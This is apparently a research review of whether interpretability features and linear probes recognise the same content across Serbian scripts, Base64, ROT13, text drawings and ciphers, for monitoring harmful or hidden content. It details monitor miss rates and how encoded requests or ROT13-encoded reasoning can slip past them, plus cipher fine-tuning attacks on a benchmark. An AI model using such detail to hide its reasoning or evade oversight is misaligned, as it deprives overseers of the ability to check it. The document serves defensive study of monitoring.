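Averaged over the two scripts, the features missed Serbian 21.0% of the time at layer 16 and 30.1% at layer 53. The miss rate for English paraphrases fell from 14.8% to 7.3%, so at layer 53 the features missed Serbian about four times as often as English paraphrases. The gap between the two Serbian scripts also grew. It was too small to distinguish from chance at layer 16, but at layer 53 the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the scripts was 1.23 to 1.48.

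The selection method exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian. Every feature tested had already fired on the English original, and the paraphrase rewords that sentence in English, so some gap would appear even if the features handled both languages equally well. The comparison between Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither to select features.

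Comparing only miss rates also makes layer 16 look better than it is. Karne tested the same features on unrelated sentences. At layer 16, they fired on about 22% of unrelated Serbian Cyrillic sentences and 79% of matching ones. At layer 53, the figures were 4% and 65%. The deeper features miss more but are much more selective, and a monitor that alerts on a fifth of unrelated text would be useless for most purposes.

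These figures count any activation above zero. At layer 31, the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its minimum firing value, so an alarm set at twice that minimum would ignore more than half of the activations. The study counts a feature that fires weakly on Cyrillic as a success, but that feature might not trigger a monitor's alarm.

In the deepest layer Karne tested in each model, using labels from Google's Gemini, the average Serbian miss rate fell with model size, from 54% for Gemma-3-1B to 33% for Gemma-3-12B and 26% for Gemma-3-27B. The rate for English paraphrases was between 6% and 10% in all three and did not fall with size. The simplest reading is that larger models represent Serbian content more like English content, though each model has its own SAEs, and their quality could account for part of the difference.

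### Why the label does not reveal the problem

At layer 40, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fires on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Another feature in that layer, labelled "diseases and conditions", fires on a sentence about infectious diseases when it is written in Cyrillic but not in Latin. Neither label suggests a problem with one alphabet, because the labeller is not given the texts on which a feature fails to fire.

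A better labelling model would probably not help. Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite wrote different labels, which led to different selections of content features, but the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses at layer 53 was 1.35 with one set of labels and 1.36 with the other. Karne suggests drawing the labeller's examples from several languages, or marking features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, but has not tested either idea.

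Karne checked 60 misses by hand, and the findings complicate the result. Karne judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described the texts that most activate their features. But the labelled concept was clearly present in only 42% of the sentences the features had missed, and at least partly present in 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

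In many of the misses, then, the feature had responded to something other than its labelled concept in the English and Russian sentences, and did not respond to it in Serbian. The feature's behaviour still changed with the alphabet, which matters for a monitor regardless of the label. Karne checked only misses, so the study can't show how often a feature misses the concept in its label. Karne also judged the examples alone and could see which script each feature had missed.

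A related feature may still capture the content when the expected one fails. For example, a more general feature for sport might fire on the Cyrillic sentence where "Olympic athletes" does not. Karne did not test this. If this is common, a monitor should combine several features. Suppose three features for a concept each miss 34.6% of Cyrillic texts and fire on 3.7% of unrelated ones, as at layer 53. If their errors were independent, an alarm triggered by any one of them would miss about 4% of Cyrillic texts and raise false alarms on about 11% of unrelated ones. Related features probably fail on many of the same texts, so the real gain would be smaller.

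### Reliability and the amount of training text

Over the four layers, the average miss rate was 10.1% for English paraphrases, 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic. Forms with less text in existence had higher miss rates. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, compared with 6–7% for Russian and under 0.3% for Serbian. In 2016, the Serbian internet domain registry estimated the split between Latin and Cyrillic in Serbian at about 70 to 30. Karne concludes that a feature's reliability on a form of content may depend on how often that form appeared in the model's training data.

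The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than the order of the four miss rates makes it look. Karne selected features that fire in English and Russian, which lowers the miss rates for both. Serbian differs from English and Russian in language as well as frequency, and Common Crawl is only a rough guide to what Gemma's training data contained. The strongest evidence is therefore the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. Even there, Cyrillic text uses about 15% more tokens, and the tokenization check ruled out a major influence only on overlap, not on the miss rates of individual features.

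Rarity could also cause misses in two ways. The model may represent content less clearly in Serbian Cyrillic because it has seen little text in that script. Or the model may represent the content well, but the SAE fits it badly because the SAE's training data also contained little such text. A linear probe on the same activations could help distinguish these cases. If the probe detected the content in Cyrillic where the feature did not, the problem would lie in the SAE, and training the SAE on more Cyrillic text might fix it.

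### A study of romanised text that seems to disagree

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They took FLORES+ sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Korean and used software to romanise them (rewrite them in Latin letters). They looked for "language-associated" units, either SAE features or individual neurons, in four Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and compared the units for the native script with those for the romanised text.

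The overlap between native-script and romanised text was usually below 0.3. The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero, so using the same letters did not make the model represent romanised Hindi like English. Even removing accents and other marks from the romanised text changed most of the units, while shuffling the words of a sentence left many of them unchanged. Verma and colleagues conclude that models process different scripts through largely separate internal representations.

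The method they used to select features explains much of the disagreement with Karne. For each SAE feature, they measured how often it fires in each language and scaled these rates so that they add up to 1. They then computed the entropy

−Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the scaled rate for language k. A feature that fires equally often in 11 languages has an entropy of about 2.40 (using natural logarithms), and one that fires only in Hindi has an entropy of zero. They kept features with low entropy. To qualify, a feature also had to fire in at least 98% of the examples, and on at least 10% of the tokens, in at least one language.

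The test excludes almost every feature that a content monitor would want. A feature for airports, for example, would fall far short of 98% because most sentences do not mention airports. If it also fired on airports in every language, its entropy would be too high. The remaining features identify little more than Hindi or Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Features for Hindi as a language could have fired in both scripts, but few did. This result does not show whether features for content still fire when the script changes.

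Karne's figures are consistent with some features being script-specific. Each Serbian text has 22 active features, and the overlap between the two alphabets is 0.73, so about three features per text change with the alphabet. If those three identify the script, both studies could be right about the features they examined.

### Other differences between the two studies

Serbian is ordinarily written in Latin script, among others, while software-romanised Japanese is rare outside textbooks. Some of the models in Verma and colleagues' study could barely read the romanised text. The researchers asked the models to translate it into English and scored each result for similarity to a reference translation. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.72 on romanised Russian, close to its 0.76 on Cyrillic, but its score on Korean fell from 0.71 in the original script to 0.20 when romanised. Verma and colleagues cite these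 scores as evidence that the models understand romanised text but still process it separately. The Russian results support this, because the model understood the romanised text and the feature overlap was still low. For Korean and Japanese, poor understanding remains a good explanation for the low overlap, since a model that can't read a romanised sentence can't represent the meaning it shares with the original.

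Model size seems to matter less. The overlap between native and romanised units rose from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. But Karne found the same general pattern of sharing in Gemma-3-1B as in the 27-billion-parameter model, so small models alone can't explain why Verma and colleagues found so little sharing.

The two studies also attached their SAEs at different places, Karne to the residual stream and Verma and colleagues to the MLPs. Shared content may be easier to find in the residual stream, because content added by an early layer can remain there without any later MLP adding it again.

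Pooling probably increases the difference. Karne looked only at the last token, which in most of these sentences is a full stop, the same in both alphabets. Verma and colleagues measured how often features fire across all tokens, most of which contain letters of one script or the other. A feature for Cyrillic letters can therefore fire on dozens of tokens in their study and may have none to fire on in Karne's. But the shared full stop can't explain the overlap between English and the Russian paraphrase, because the unrelated Russian sentences usually end in one too.

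An experiment on single words helps to separate these explanations. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) also studied romanised Hindi in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but tested directly whether the activations carry a word's concept. They gave the model a prompt to translate a word, such as the Hindi for "elephant", into Italian. They then copied the residual stream at that word's last token, from one layer onwards, into a prompt asking for the Italian translation of a different word. If the copied activations carry the concept, the model should answer with the Italian for "elephant".

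They did this once with the Hindi word in its native script and once with it romanised, and compared the probabilities of the correct answer. The curves across layers were nearly identical. The KL divergence between them, which measures how much two distributions differ, was below 0.01, and it stayed that low when they averaged activations over five Indian languages. The model seems to represent the concept behind a common word in much the same way in both scripts.

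Saji and colleagues' study used the same model family and size as Verma and colleagues' study and shared one language with it, so neither size nor romanisation itself can explain the different results. What they measured could explain them, because Saji and colleagues tested whether the concept carries over, while Verma and colleagues tested whether signs of the language do. However, Saji and colleagues used common words with several worked examples in the prompt, and they copied whole activation vectors, not SAE features. Two vectors can have the same effect on a translation even if an SAE splits them into different features.

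### Where the script reappears

Script-specific units affect at least the model's writing. Verma and colleagues replaced the values of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that they had linked to Hindi only in its native script with averages from English text. Many continuations switched from Hindi to fluent English. Replacing the values of neurons active for both native-script and romanised Hindi raised the model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next token) by only about 5%.

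Saji and colleagues found further evidence that models select the script in their later layers. They used the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last, to see which word the model would predict at that point. When Llama-2 7B translated "door" into Hindi, pieces of the romanised word "darwaza" appeared between layers 20 and 29, before the model produced the word in Devanagari. They saw similar romanised forms in intermediate layers for six of the seven languages they measured, all except Chinese. When they asked for the answer in romanised form, it emerged one or two layers earlier than in the native script.

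These results fit the drop in overlap that Karne measured in the late layers. A shared feature is more likely to work before the model starts converting the concept into a particular script. But the logit lens results concern the words a model is about to write, and a monitor for encoded requests depends on how the model reads those requests.

### Whether the shared features do anything

Two texts can activate the same feature even if the model uses it differently in each. The strongest causal evidence for shared use across languages comes from grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied concepts such as number, gender and tense by training SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages.

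For each concept and language, they fitted a linear probe to predict whether the concept was present, then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the probe's prediction. They compared the 32 most influential features across languages and found overlaps of up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

They then removed features and measured how well the probes still worked. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced average performance in Llama-3-8B to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small number of features shared by many languages.

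This is better evidence than overlap, but it shows only what the probes depend on, and the model itself might use other information. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed the values of these features during translation, aiming to change only the tense, gender or number of the output, and report that this gave them precise control. The most useful feature for a monitor would pass both tests, because it would be hard to keep a text from activating a feature that the model needs to understand it.

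There are two reasons not to expect as much sharing for harmful content. First, grammatical number appears in almost every sentence, while instructions for a weapon are rare, and Karne's results suggest that features may be less reliable on rarer material. Second, these SAEs were trained mostly on English text. An SAE trained on little Turkish may reuse its feature for English plurals instead of learning a separate one, so the sharing that Brinkmann and colleagues measured could partly result from their choice of training data. They did check that the SAEs reconstruct other languages well.

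### From Serbian to ciphers

The Serbian comparison shows that two texts with different tokens can activate mostly the same features at the end of a sentence. This answers one objection to monitoring encoded text, that a feature learned from one set of tokens can't respond to another. The comparison also gives a reference point for miss rates when no one is trying to hide anything. A feature that works in English and Russian still misses 21% to 30% of Serbian sentences, even though the model reads Serbian.

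The Serbian comparison can't show whether a model treats a cipher in the same way, because Gemma's training data includes ordinary Serbian text in both alphabets. Gemma can learn the meanings of "овде" and "ovde" separately, from the words around them, so it never has to convert one alphabet into the other while reading. With an unfamiliar cipher, the model has to work out the letters before it can represent the content, which may take several layers or fail altogether. Shared features might then appear later than the lower-middle layers where overlap peaked in Karne's study, and the model might not have finished decoding by the last token.

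ROT13 and Base64 fall between these cases, since both occur on the web but much less often than ordinary prose. If reliability depends on frequency, features should miss them more often than they miss Serbian Cyrillic. Karne's data aren't enough to calculate how much more often, because the rates come from three languages and a model might handle ROT13 as a rule to apply to English instead of as another rare language. Base64 is further from the Serbian case because it doesn't replace letters one for one.

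The FLORES+ sentences are also harmless. They include news about disasters and accidents, but no requests for help with a crime, so the study doesn't test the features that a safety monitor would use.

Researchers could fairly easily use Karne's materials to test ciphers directly. They could add a ROT13 version of each English sentence, its paraphrase and its unrelated partner, then measure the same features at every layer. They would also need to ask the model to decode each text, to separate sentences it can't read from sentences it reads without activating the feature. Using a newly invented letter substitution, with the key in the prompt, would remove the influence of training data.

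## What is seen inside models that read Base64, ROT13 and text drawings

A model can learn both Serbian alphabets from ordinary prose, but little ordinary prose is written in ROT13 or Base64. Most of the evidence from inside models that process these encodings comes from inspecting features one at a time, or from a single model trained to reason in ROT13, so none of it is as well controlled as Karne's comparison of 300 sentences.

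### Three features for Base64

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early Anthropic study, contains the most carefully described features for an encoding. The team trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, far smaller than any model in practical use. Their smallest dictionary had 512 features, one of which seemed to fire on every token of a Base64 string. In a dictionary of 4,096 features for the same model, three features divided up those tokens, an example of feature splitting.

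One of the three Base64 features fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, probably because of the tokenizer. It merges two adjacent digits in a Base64 string into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is not a digit. The digit feature therefore raises the probability of further digits much less than the letter feature does.

The third feature was harder to explain. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then ran the strongest examples for this feature and for the letter and digit features through a Base64 decoder. Only the third feature's examples contained stretches that decode to readable ASCII text (ASCII is the standard numbering of English letters, digits and punctuation).

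Even a tiny model had a feature for Base64 that encodes readable text, but this doesn't show that the model could read the text, because such Base64 has a pattern that can be detected without decoding it. Base64 splits every three bytes into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one character. A printable ASCII byte has a value from 32 to 126, so its first six bits form a number from 8 to 31. The Base64 alphabet writes those numbers as the letters I to Z and a to f. The first of every four characters is therefore always one of the same 24 letters, out of a possible 64 characters.

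The Base64 form of "Stay here!" follows this rule. Its four groups, U3Rh, eSBo, ZXJl and IQ==, begin with U, e, Z and I. In random data, all four groups would begin with one of those 24 letters only about 2% of the time. Similar restrictions apply to the second and third characters. A model could learn these regularities from character statistics without decoding any words, and this seems more likely than decoding in a one-layer model.

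The letter feature is also a surface feature. Consistent with this, it makes the model more likely to output tokens that plausibly continue a Base64 string, such as "zf" and "mF". A second one-layer model, trained from different random starting values, had a feature whose activations correlated with those of the letter feature at 0.85. Hexadecimal strings, which look like Base64 to a person, had a separate feature.

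Features like these could let an operator find Base64 in a stream of messages with little compute and send it to a decoder.

### Telling an encoding feature from a content feature

Neuronpedia has an entry for a feature in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled "cipher". The feature fires on about 7 in every 100,000 tokens. "Cipher" is first among the tokens the feature makes more likely, but its weight of 0.07 is no higher than the weights of ".getConfig" and "nature". The entry lists no known activations, so a reader can't tell whether the feature fires on ciphertext or on English sentences about ciphers.

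A feature in layer 17 of the model's base version has a more promising label on Neuronpedia, written by GPT-4o-mini: "special characters or encoded text that may represent a certain format or data type". The label suggests that the feature responds to the appearance of encoded text, but it is only a reason to test the feature, because Karne's hand checks found many cases where a feature responded to something other than its labelled concept.

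Four kinds of text would be enough for a first test. The table shows how three ideal features would respond to them.

| Text | Feature for ciphers as a topic | Feature for Base64 | Feature for burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English article about the history of ciphers | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Cake recipe in Base64 | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Request for a burglary plan in English | Silent | Silent | Fires |
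| The same request in Base64 | Silent | Fires | Fires |

The last row is the case a monitor has to handle, and the cake recipe is the harmless control in the same encoding.

The prompt should also contain no instruction such as "decode this Base64", because a feature for ciphers as a topic could fire on the instruction and be mistaken for a feature for ciphertext.

### Features that follow content into other forms

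Much better evidence for content features comes from a larger model, though none of the forms it covers are ciphers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million features, one of which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Greek, Korean, Russian and Vietnamese, after removing any English in parentheses. In every language, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features. It responded both to the Russian sentence, which translates the name into Russian words for "golden gate", and to the Greek one, which spells out the English name in Greek letters.

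The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though the researchers trained the SAE only on text. Shared tokens can't explain this, but Claude could have learned the connection from captioned pictures, just as it could have learned the Greek name from Greek articles about San Francisco. Neither the Greek result nor the picture result shows that the feature would fire on the name in a cipher that Claude has to decode letter by letter.

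One feature for computer code fires on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python function, and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, two languages that look quite different. It doesn't fire on spelling mistakes in English prose, but it does fire on division by zero. The feature also affects how the model interprets code. When Templeton and colleagues raised its value while the model processed correct code, the model reported an error that didn't exist. When they pushed the value far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

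Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. It fires on the name "bar" if the code defines "bar" as addition, but not if the code defines it as multiplication. It also fires if "bar" only calls another function that does the adding. The name itself has nothing to do with addition, so the model must work out its meaning from the prompt. Reading a cipher whose key is in the prompt is similar, although the model has to look up every letter instead of one name.

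Models also read drawings made of text, such as ASCII art, which forms a picture by arranging keyboard characters, and SVG, which is code that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates. Anthropic researchers reported in *Visual Features Across Modalities* (2025) that a feature that fires on the eyes of a face in ASCII art also fires on eyes in SVG code and in prose in several languages. They found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats. A circle in SVG code activates the eye feature only if the surrounding code draws a face.

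The finding matters for encoded text mainly because the feature depends on context. No character in the drawing means "eye", so the model must combine the parts before the feature can fire. A word drawn in large letters made of smaller characters would be harder, because the model has to recognise each letter and then read the word.

These examples show that a feature can fire on the same content in several forms, but not how often it fails to. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present than to measure whether the concept is present when the feature fires. The first measurement gives the miss rate, which is needed to evaluate a monitor. They also found several features for dangerous content, but warn against reading too much into their existence.

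In their results on rare concepts, a dictionary was more than 50% likely to include a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency per token exceeded roughly one divided by the number of features in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features in use, so its threshold was around one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Requests for a burglary plan in ROT13 are presumably much rarer than that, so even a very large dictionary is unlikely to have a feature for exactly that combination. A monitor would have to rely on a general burglary feature that also fires on the ROT13 version.

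A missing feature would not show that the model can't read the text. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

### A model that reasons in ROT13

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) is the most direct look at a cipher inside a large model. It studies whether someone who has a model's activations but doesn't know its cipher could recover what it was reasoning about. The methods are the logit lens and simple probes, not an SAE.

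They first had to build a model that reasoned in ROT13, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected its responses to ordinary user prompts, converted the reasoning into ROT13 and left the answers in English. They then fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of these examples using low-rank adaptation, which limits the change to each weight matrix to a few independent directions, eight in this case.

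To test the fine-tuned model, the researchers wrote or generated 50 questions that each need two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before it can answer Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. Allowing for misspellings, its ROT13 reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%. The reasoning was therefore mostly sensible, and the researchers could convert it back to English and use that text to check any other decoding method.

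One experiment used the logit lens to measure the probability of the English version of each word in the ROT13 reasoning while the model was writing that word. This probability was highest around layer 58 of 80. While the model wrote "pncvgny", its later layers favoured "capital".

To turn the single words into a readable transcript, Fang and Marks took the most likely token at each position, dropped repeated words and had Llama-8B rewrite the result as a paragraph. Llama-70B then rated from 0 to 10 how closely each paragraph matched the true reasoning.

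| Text given to the grader | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Raw ROT13, without decoding | 3.3 |
| Layer 40, rewritten | 5.7 |
| Layer 58, rewritten | 7.7 |
| Average of layers 54 to 62, rewritten | 7.8 |
| Layer 58, confident tokens only, rewritten | 8.5 |

Undecoded ROT13 text already scores above zero. From that baseline, the best method closed about three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score. Leaving out tokens with low lens scores helped much more than averaging several layers.

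Fang and Marks call the method unsupervised because it translates without using the cipher's rule. However, they used the rule to choose layer 58, which they found by comparing the lens's output with the correct English words. Someone with an unknown code could try several layers and keep the most coherent transcript, but the published scores don't show how well that would work.

The rewritten paragraphs also contain confident mistakes. On a question about the US secretary of state in 2009, the model's ROT13 reasoning identifies her as Hillary Clinton. The lens transcript contains "Cond" several times, and Llama-8B turned this into a statement that Condoleezza Rice held the office. Rice was secretary until January 2009, so the lens may have picked up an alternative that the model represented internally but didn't write. It may equally have picked up noise. In the Sally Ride example, the rewritten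 paragraph adds her year of birth, which isn't in the original reasoning, and wrongly gives her birthplace as Sacramento. A monitor could still use these paragraphs to identify the topic, but they aren't reliable for names and dates.

### A probe made from plain English

A smaller experiment in the same study addresses shared features more directly. Fang and Marks took a name such as "Sally Ride" in plain English, recorded the activation at its last token and subtracted the activations for random words to get a direction for the concept at every layer. They then measured how closely the model's activations aligned with that direction while the model wrote its reasoning in ROT13.

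The similarity peaked where the ROT13 text mentioned the concept and was higher there than around randomly chosen positions. The difference was largest around layer 20 and declined slowly after that. The question doesn't mention Sally Ride or California, so the match can't come from those words appearing in the prompt.

This is good evidence that a direction found in English can respond to the same concept in a cipher. An SAE feature also has a direction, so a feature for Sally Ride might respond this way too. But an SAE feature fires only if its encoder gives it a value above the threshold, and another feature may absorb the concept in ROT13 text. Fang and Marks also measured an average similarity, which doesn't give a miss rate or false positive rate.

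The logit lens can only detect information in the form that the last layer uses to choose a token, so it tends to work best late in a model. Its peak near layer 58, compared with near layer 20 for the probes, therefore doesn't mean that the model finds the word for the concept 38 layers after representing it. Saji and colleagues found a comparable pattern in a model that was about to write Hindi, where romanised words appeared in the late layers. In both experiments, the lens mostly shows the model preparing its output. The probe result is a better guide for choosing which layer to monitor for concepts.

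Both experiments also concern text that the model wrote itself. At each token the model reads the letters it has already written and prepares the next ones, so the measurements mix reading with writing, whereas monitoring a user's ROT13 message involves only reading.

Fang and Marks raise a more serious limitation. They trained the model on translations of its own earlier answers, making small changes to its weights. The easiest way to learn the task may have been to keep reasoning in English internally and convert each word to ROT13 near the end. A model that developed its own code during reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers, might use one that doesn't map onto English words, and its activations might resemble those for English much less. The logit lens's success on this model is therefore weak evidence that it could read such a code. The result is more relevant to cases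 where a user sends a standard cipher to an ordinary model, because that model also learned most of its concepts from plain text.

### How well models read and reason in ciphers

A feature cannot respond to content that the model fails to recover. Fang and Marks fine-tuned their model to reason in ROT13 because prompting didn't work. Several open-weight models, including Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, produced no legible ROT13 reasoning even when asked for the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but they could not use it because its weights are not public.

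Decoding a cipher is easier than reasoning in it, but earlier models often failed at decoding too. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded ROT13 correctly 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 was also much better at ROT13 than at a shift of two letters, which is no harder to apply but much rarer online. It evidently relied partly on familiarity with the cipher and partly on guesses about what the text probably said.

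Monitors can fail when a model guesses at encoded text. If the model misreads an unusual request as a more ordinary one, a feature for the true content may not fire, and a feature for the guessed content may fire instead. The model could also guess a harmful phrase in a harmless message. A better SAE would not correct either error, because both would come from the model's reading of the text.

*All Code, No Thought* (2025) compared reading with reasoning across 28 ciphers and up to ten models, some fine-tuned and some only prompted. It measured reasoning by accuracy on mathematics problems. A model's accuracy could fall sharply when it had to reason in a cipher, even one it could translate accurately into English. The strongest models reasoned well in common ciphers such as ROT13 but struggled with less familiar ones, and models did better with ciphers that appeared more often in pretraining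 data. Adding more fine-tuning data improved the results only slowly.

A monitor that checks incoming messages only needs features that represent what a message is about, so a model's ability to translate a cipher is a better guide to how well the monitor will work than its ability to reason in the cipher. Checking the model's own hidden reasoning requires features that represent several steps of reasoning in the cipher. A model that reasons badly in a cipher benefits less from hiding its reasoning there.

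The figures for simple ciphers come from older models, so current models probably read and reason in more of these ciphers. Strong encryption is different. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, asked models which of seven methods had been used to encrypt a file. The models were right 30.8% of the time from the encrypted data alone, compared with 14.3% for random guessing, and 71.7% of the time when they also had the file's name and other details.

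Naming the method is much easier than recovering the content, which should be impossible without the key. The 41-point difference also shows how much models can rely on clues outside the ciphertext. If a test of an encoding feature leaves the word "Base64" in the prompt, the feature may likewise be responding to that word and not to the encoded text.

If a model can't understand an encoded request for help with a burglary, a monitor that reads the model's features may not detect the request, but the model can't help with the burglary either, unless it later decodes the message step by step in its written reasoning or with a program. In that case, the features may stay inactive while the model reads the message and activate once the decoded text appears. A monitor that checks only the user's message would miss the request, but one that also checks the reasoning and the tool's output could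 catch it in plain English.

### Descriptions of activations in ordinary language

A newer method could in principle describe the content of enciphered text even if the SAE has no suitable feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the SAE's list of features with a written description. One copy of the language model turns an activation into text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation, with training that rewards the pair for getting close to the original. The versions evaluated in the paper recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

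A natural language autoencoder's descriptions can include things that the visible text doesn't contain. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word appeared. In a separate test, AI agents had to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Agents with a natural language autoencoder did better than the baselines, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

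The published evaluations don't appear to include ROT13, Base64 or other ciphers. The method is worth testing on encoded text before anyone relies on it, because its descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The theme alone could be enough for monitoring, where detecting that a message concerns a weapon matters more than recovering its exact wording.

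With ciphers, it would also be unclear which model did the decoding. Suppose the activation at the end of "Fgnl urer!" encodes the letters but not their meaning. The copy that writes the description is a full language model, so it might decode the letters itself and report a request to stay. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the describing model could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. This might not matter to an operator who only wants to catch harmful messages, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the original model understood the message.

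Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee truthful descriptions either. Before the main training, the describing model learns from another model's guesses about what an activation might represent. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* varied those guesses for Qwen2.5-7B. When the guesses were entirely implausible, the finished autoencoder still reconstructed activations almost as well as usual, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

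The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens of description for each activation. Maskey and colleagues tested Morse code texts that averaged 661 tokens, so describing every token of one text would take about 330,000 tokens. An operator could instead describe a sample of tokens, or use the method only on messages flagged by a check that needs less compute. An SAE or a linear probe needs only a few matrix operations per token and could run on every message.

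### From recognising an encoding to representing its meaning

The evidence suggests that a model performs several operations on an encoded message, but no experiment has traced one message through all of them.

| What the model does | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the encoding | Base64 features in two one-layer models | Shown for Base64 in very small models |
| Recovers letters or words | Models can write out the decoded text | Shown in their answers; where it happens inside the model is inferred |
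| Represents the meaning | Probes made from English names respond to ROT13 mentions | Shown on average, in one fine-tuned model and in its own writing |
| Activates the SAE feature for the same content in English | Features shared across languages, pictures and drawings | Inferred for ciphers |

The order of the rows is partly a guess, because a model may not need to identify ROT13 before it reads a common word in it. If "uryyb" appears often enough online, the model could learn that it means "hello" as it would learn a foreign word, without decoding the letters. That shortcut would work only for frequent words, which fits GPT-4's better results on likely text, and it could not work for a newly invented cipher.

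This shortcut works less well for Base64 because a word's characters depend on its position, as the two forms of "here" showed. A word can align with the groups of four characters in three ways, and the characters at its edges also depend on the neighbouring words. A model could still memorise the common forms, but there are more of them and each is rarer. Shared features might therefore work for ROT13 but fail for Base64 in the same model, even if it can decode both when it can write out the steps.

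## Probes tested on harmful requests written in ciphers

Researchers have tested linear probes, rather than SAE features, as monitors on harmful requests written in ciphers. The closest direct test is the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), which Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) built in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*.

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. A customer could train a model to answer harmful requests in a cipher, and the company's text filters might not recognise the requests or the answers. CIFR measures how well a monitor catches such requests without disrupting ordinary customers.

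### The models and the probe

Every model in CIFR is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some are for harmless purposes, such as general question answering or protein biology. Seven others answer harmful requests, each in its own cipher:

- ASCII codes replace characters with numbers.
- Walnut50, Walnut51 and Walnut52 are letter substitutions that differ only in their random alphabets.
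- Keyed Polybius is a substitution cipher from another family.
- StartSpeak and EndSpeak hide a message inside ordinary-looking text.

Youstra and colleagues tried two more secure ciphers as well, but left them out because the model could not produce harmful answers in them.

The probe takes the activation at the last token of the input, in layer 32 of 80. It converts a weighted sum of that activation into a probability of harm and flags the input if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Youstra and colleagues trained one probe on activations from eight fine-tuned models, four harmless and four that use ciphers. They tested it on new prompts, including some in three ciphers absent from its training.

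They chose layer 32 because it scored slightly higher than the others. Most middle layers did about as well, and only the very first and last layers were clearly worse, so this choice probably didn't inflate the results much.

### How many requests each monitor caught

The comparison included three other monitors. One was OpenAI's moderation service, a text filter that scores messages for several kinds of harm. The other two were a 2024 Claude Sonnet model and the fine-tuned model itself, given similar prompts to judge whether the content was safe.

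| Cipher | In the probe's training data | Probe | Fine-tuned model | Claude Sonnet | Text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII codes | Yes | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Walnut50 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Walnut51 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| StartSpeak | Yes | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.458 | 0.000 |
| Walnut52 | No | 0.968 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| EndSpeak | No | 0.993 | 0.885 | 0.807 | 0.002 |
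| Keyed Polybius | No | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The figures are accuracies, but because every ciphered test prompt is harmful, each is also the share of requests that the monitor caught. The probe missed 3.2%, 0.7% and 0.5% of requests in the three new ciphers. On the harmless fine-tuned models, its accuracy was at least 0.996.

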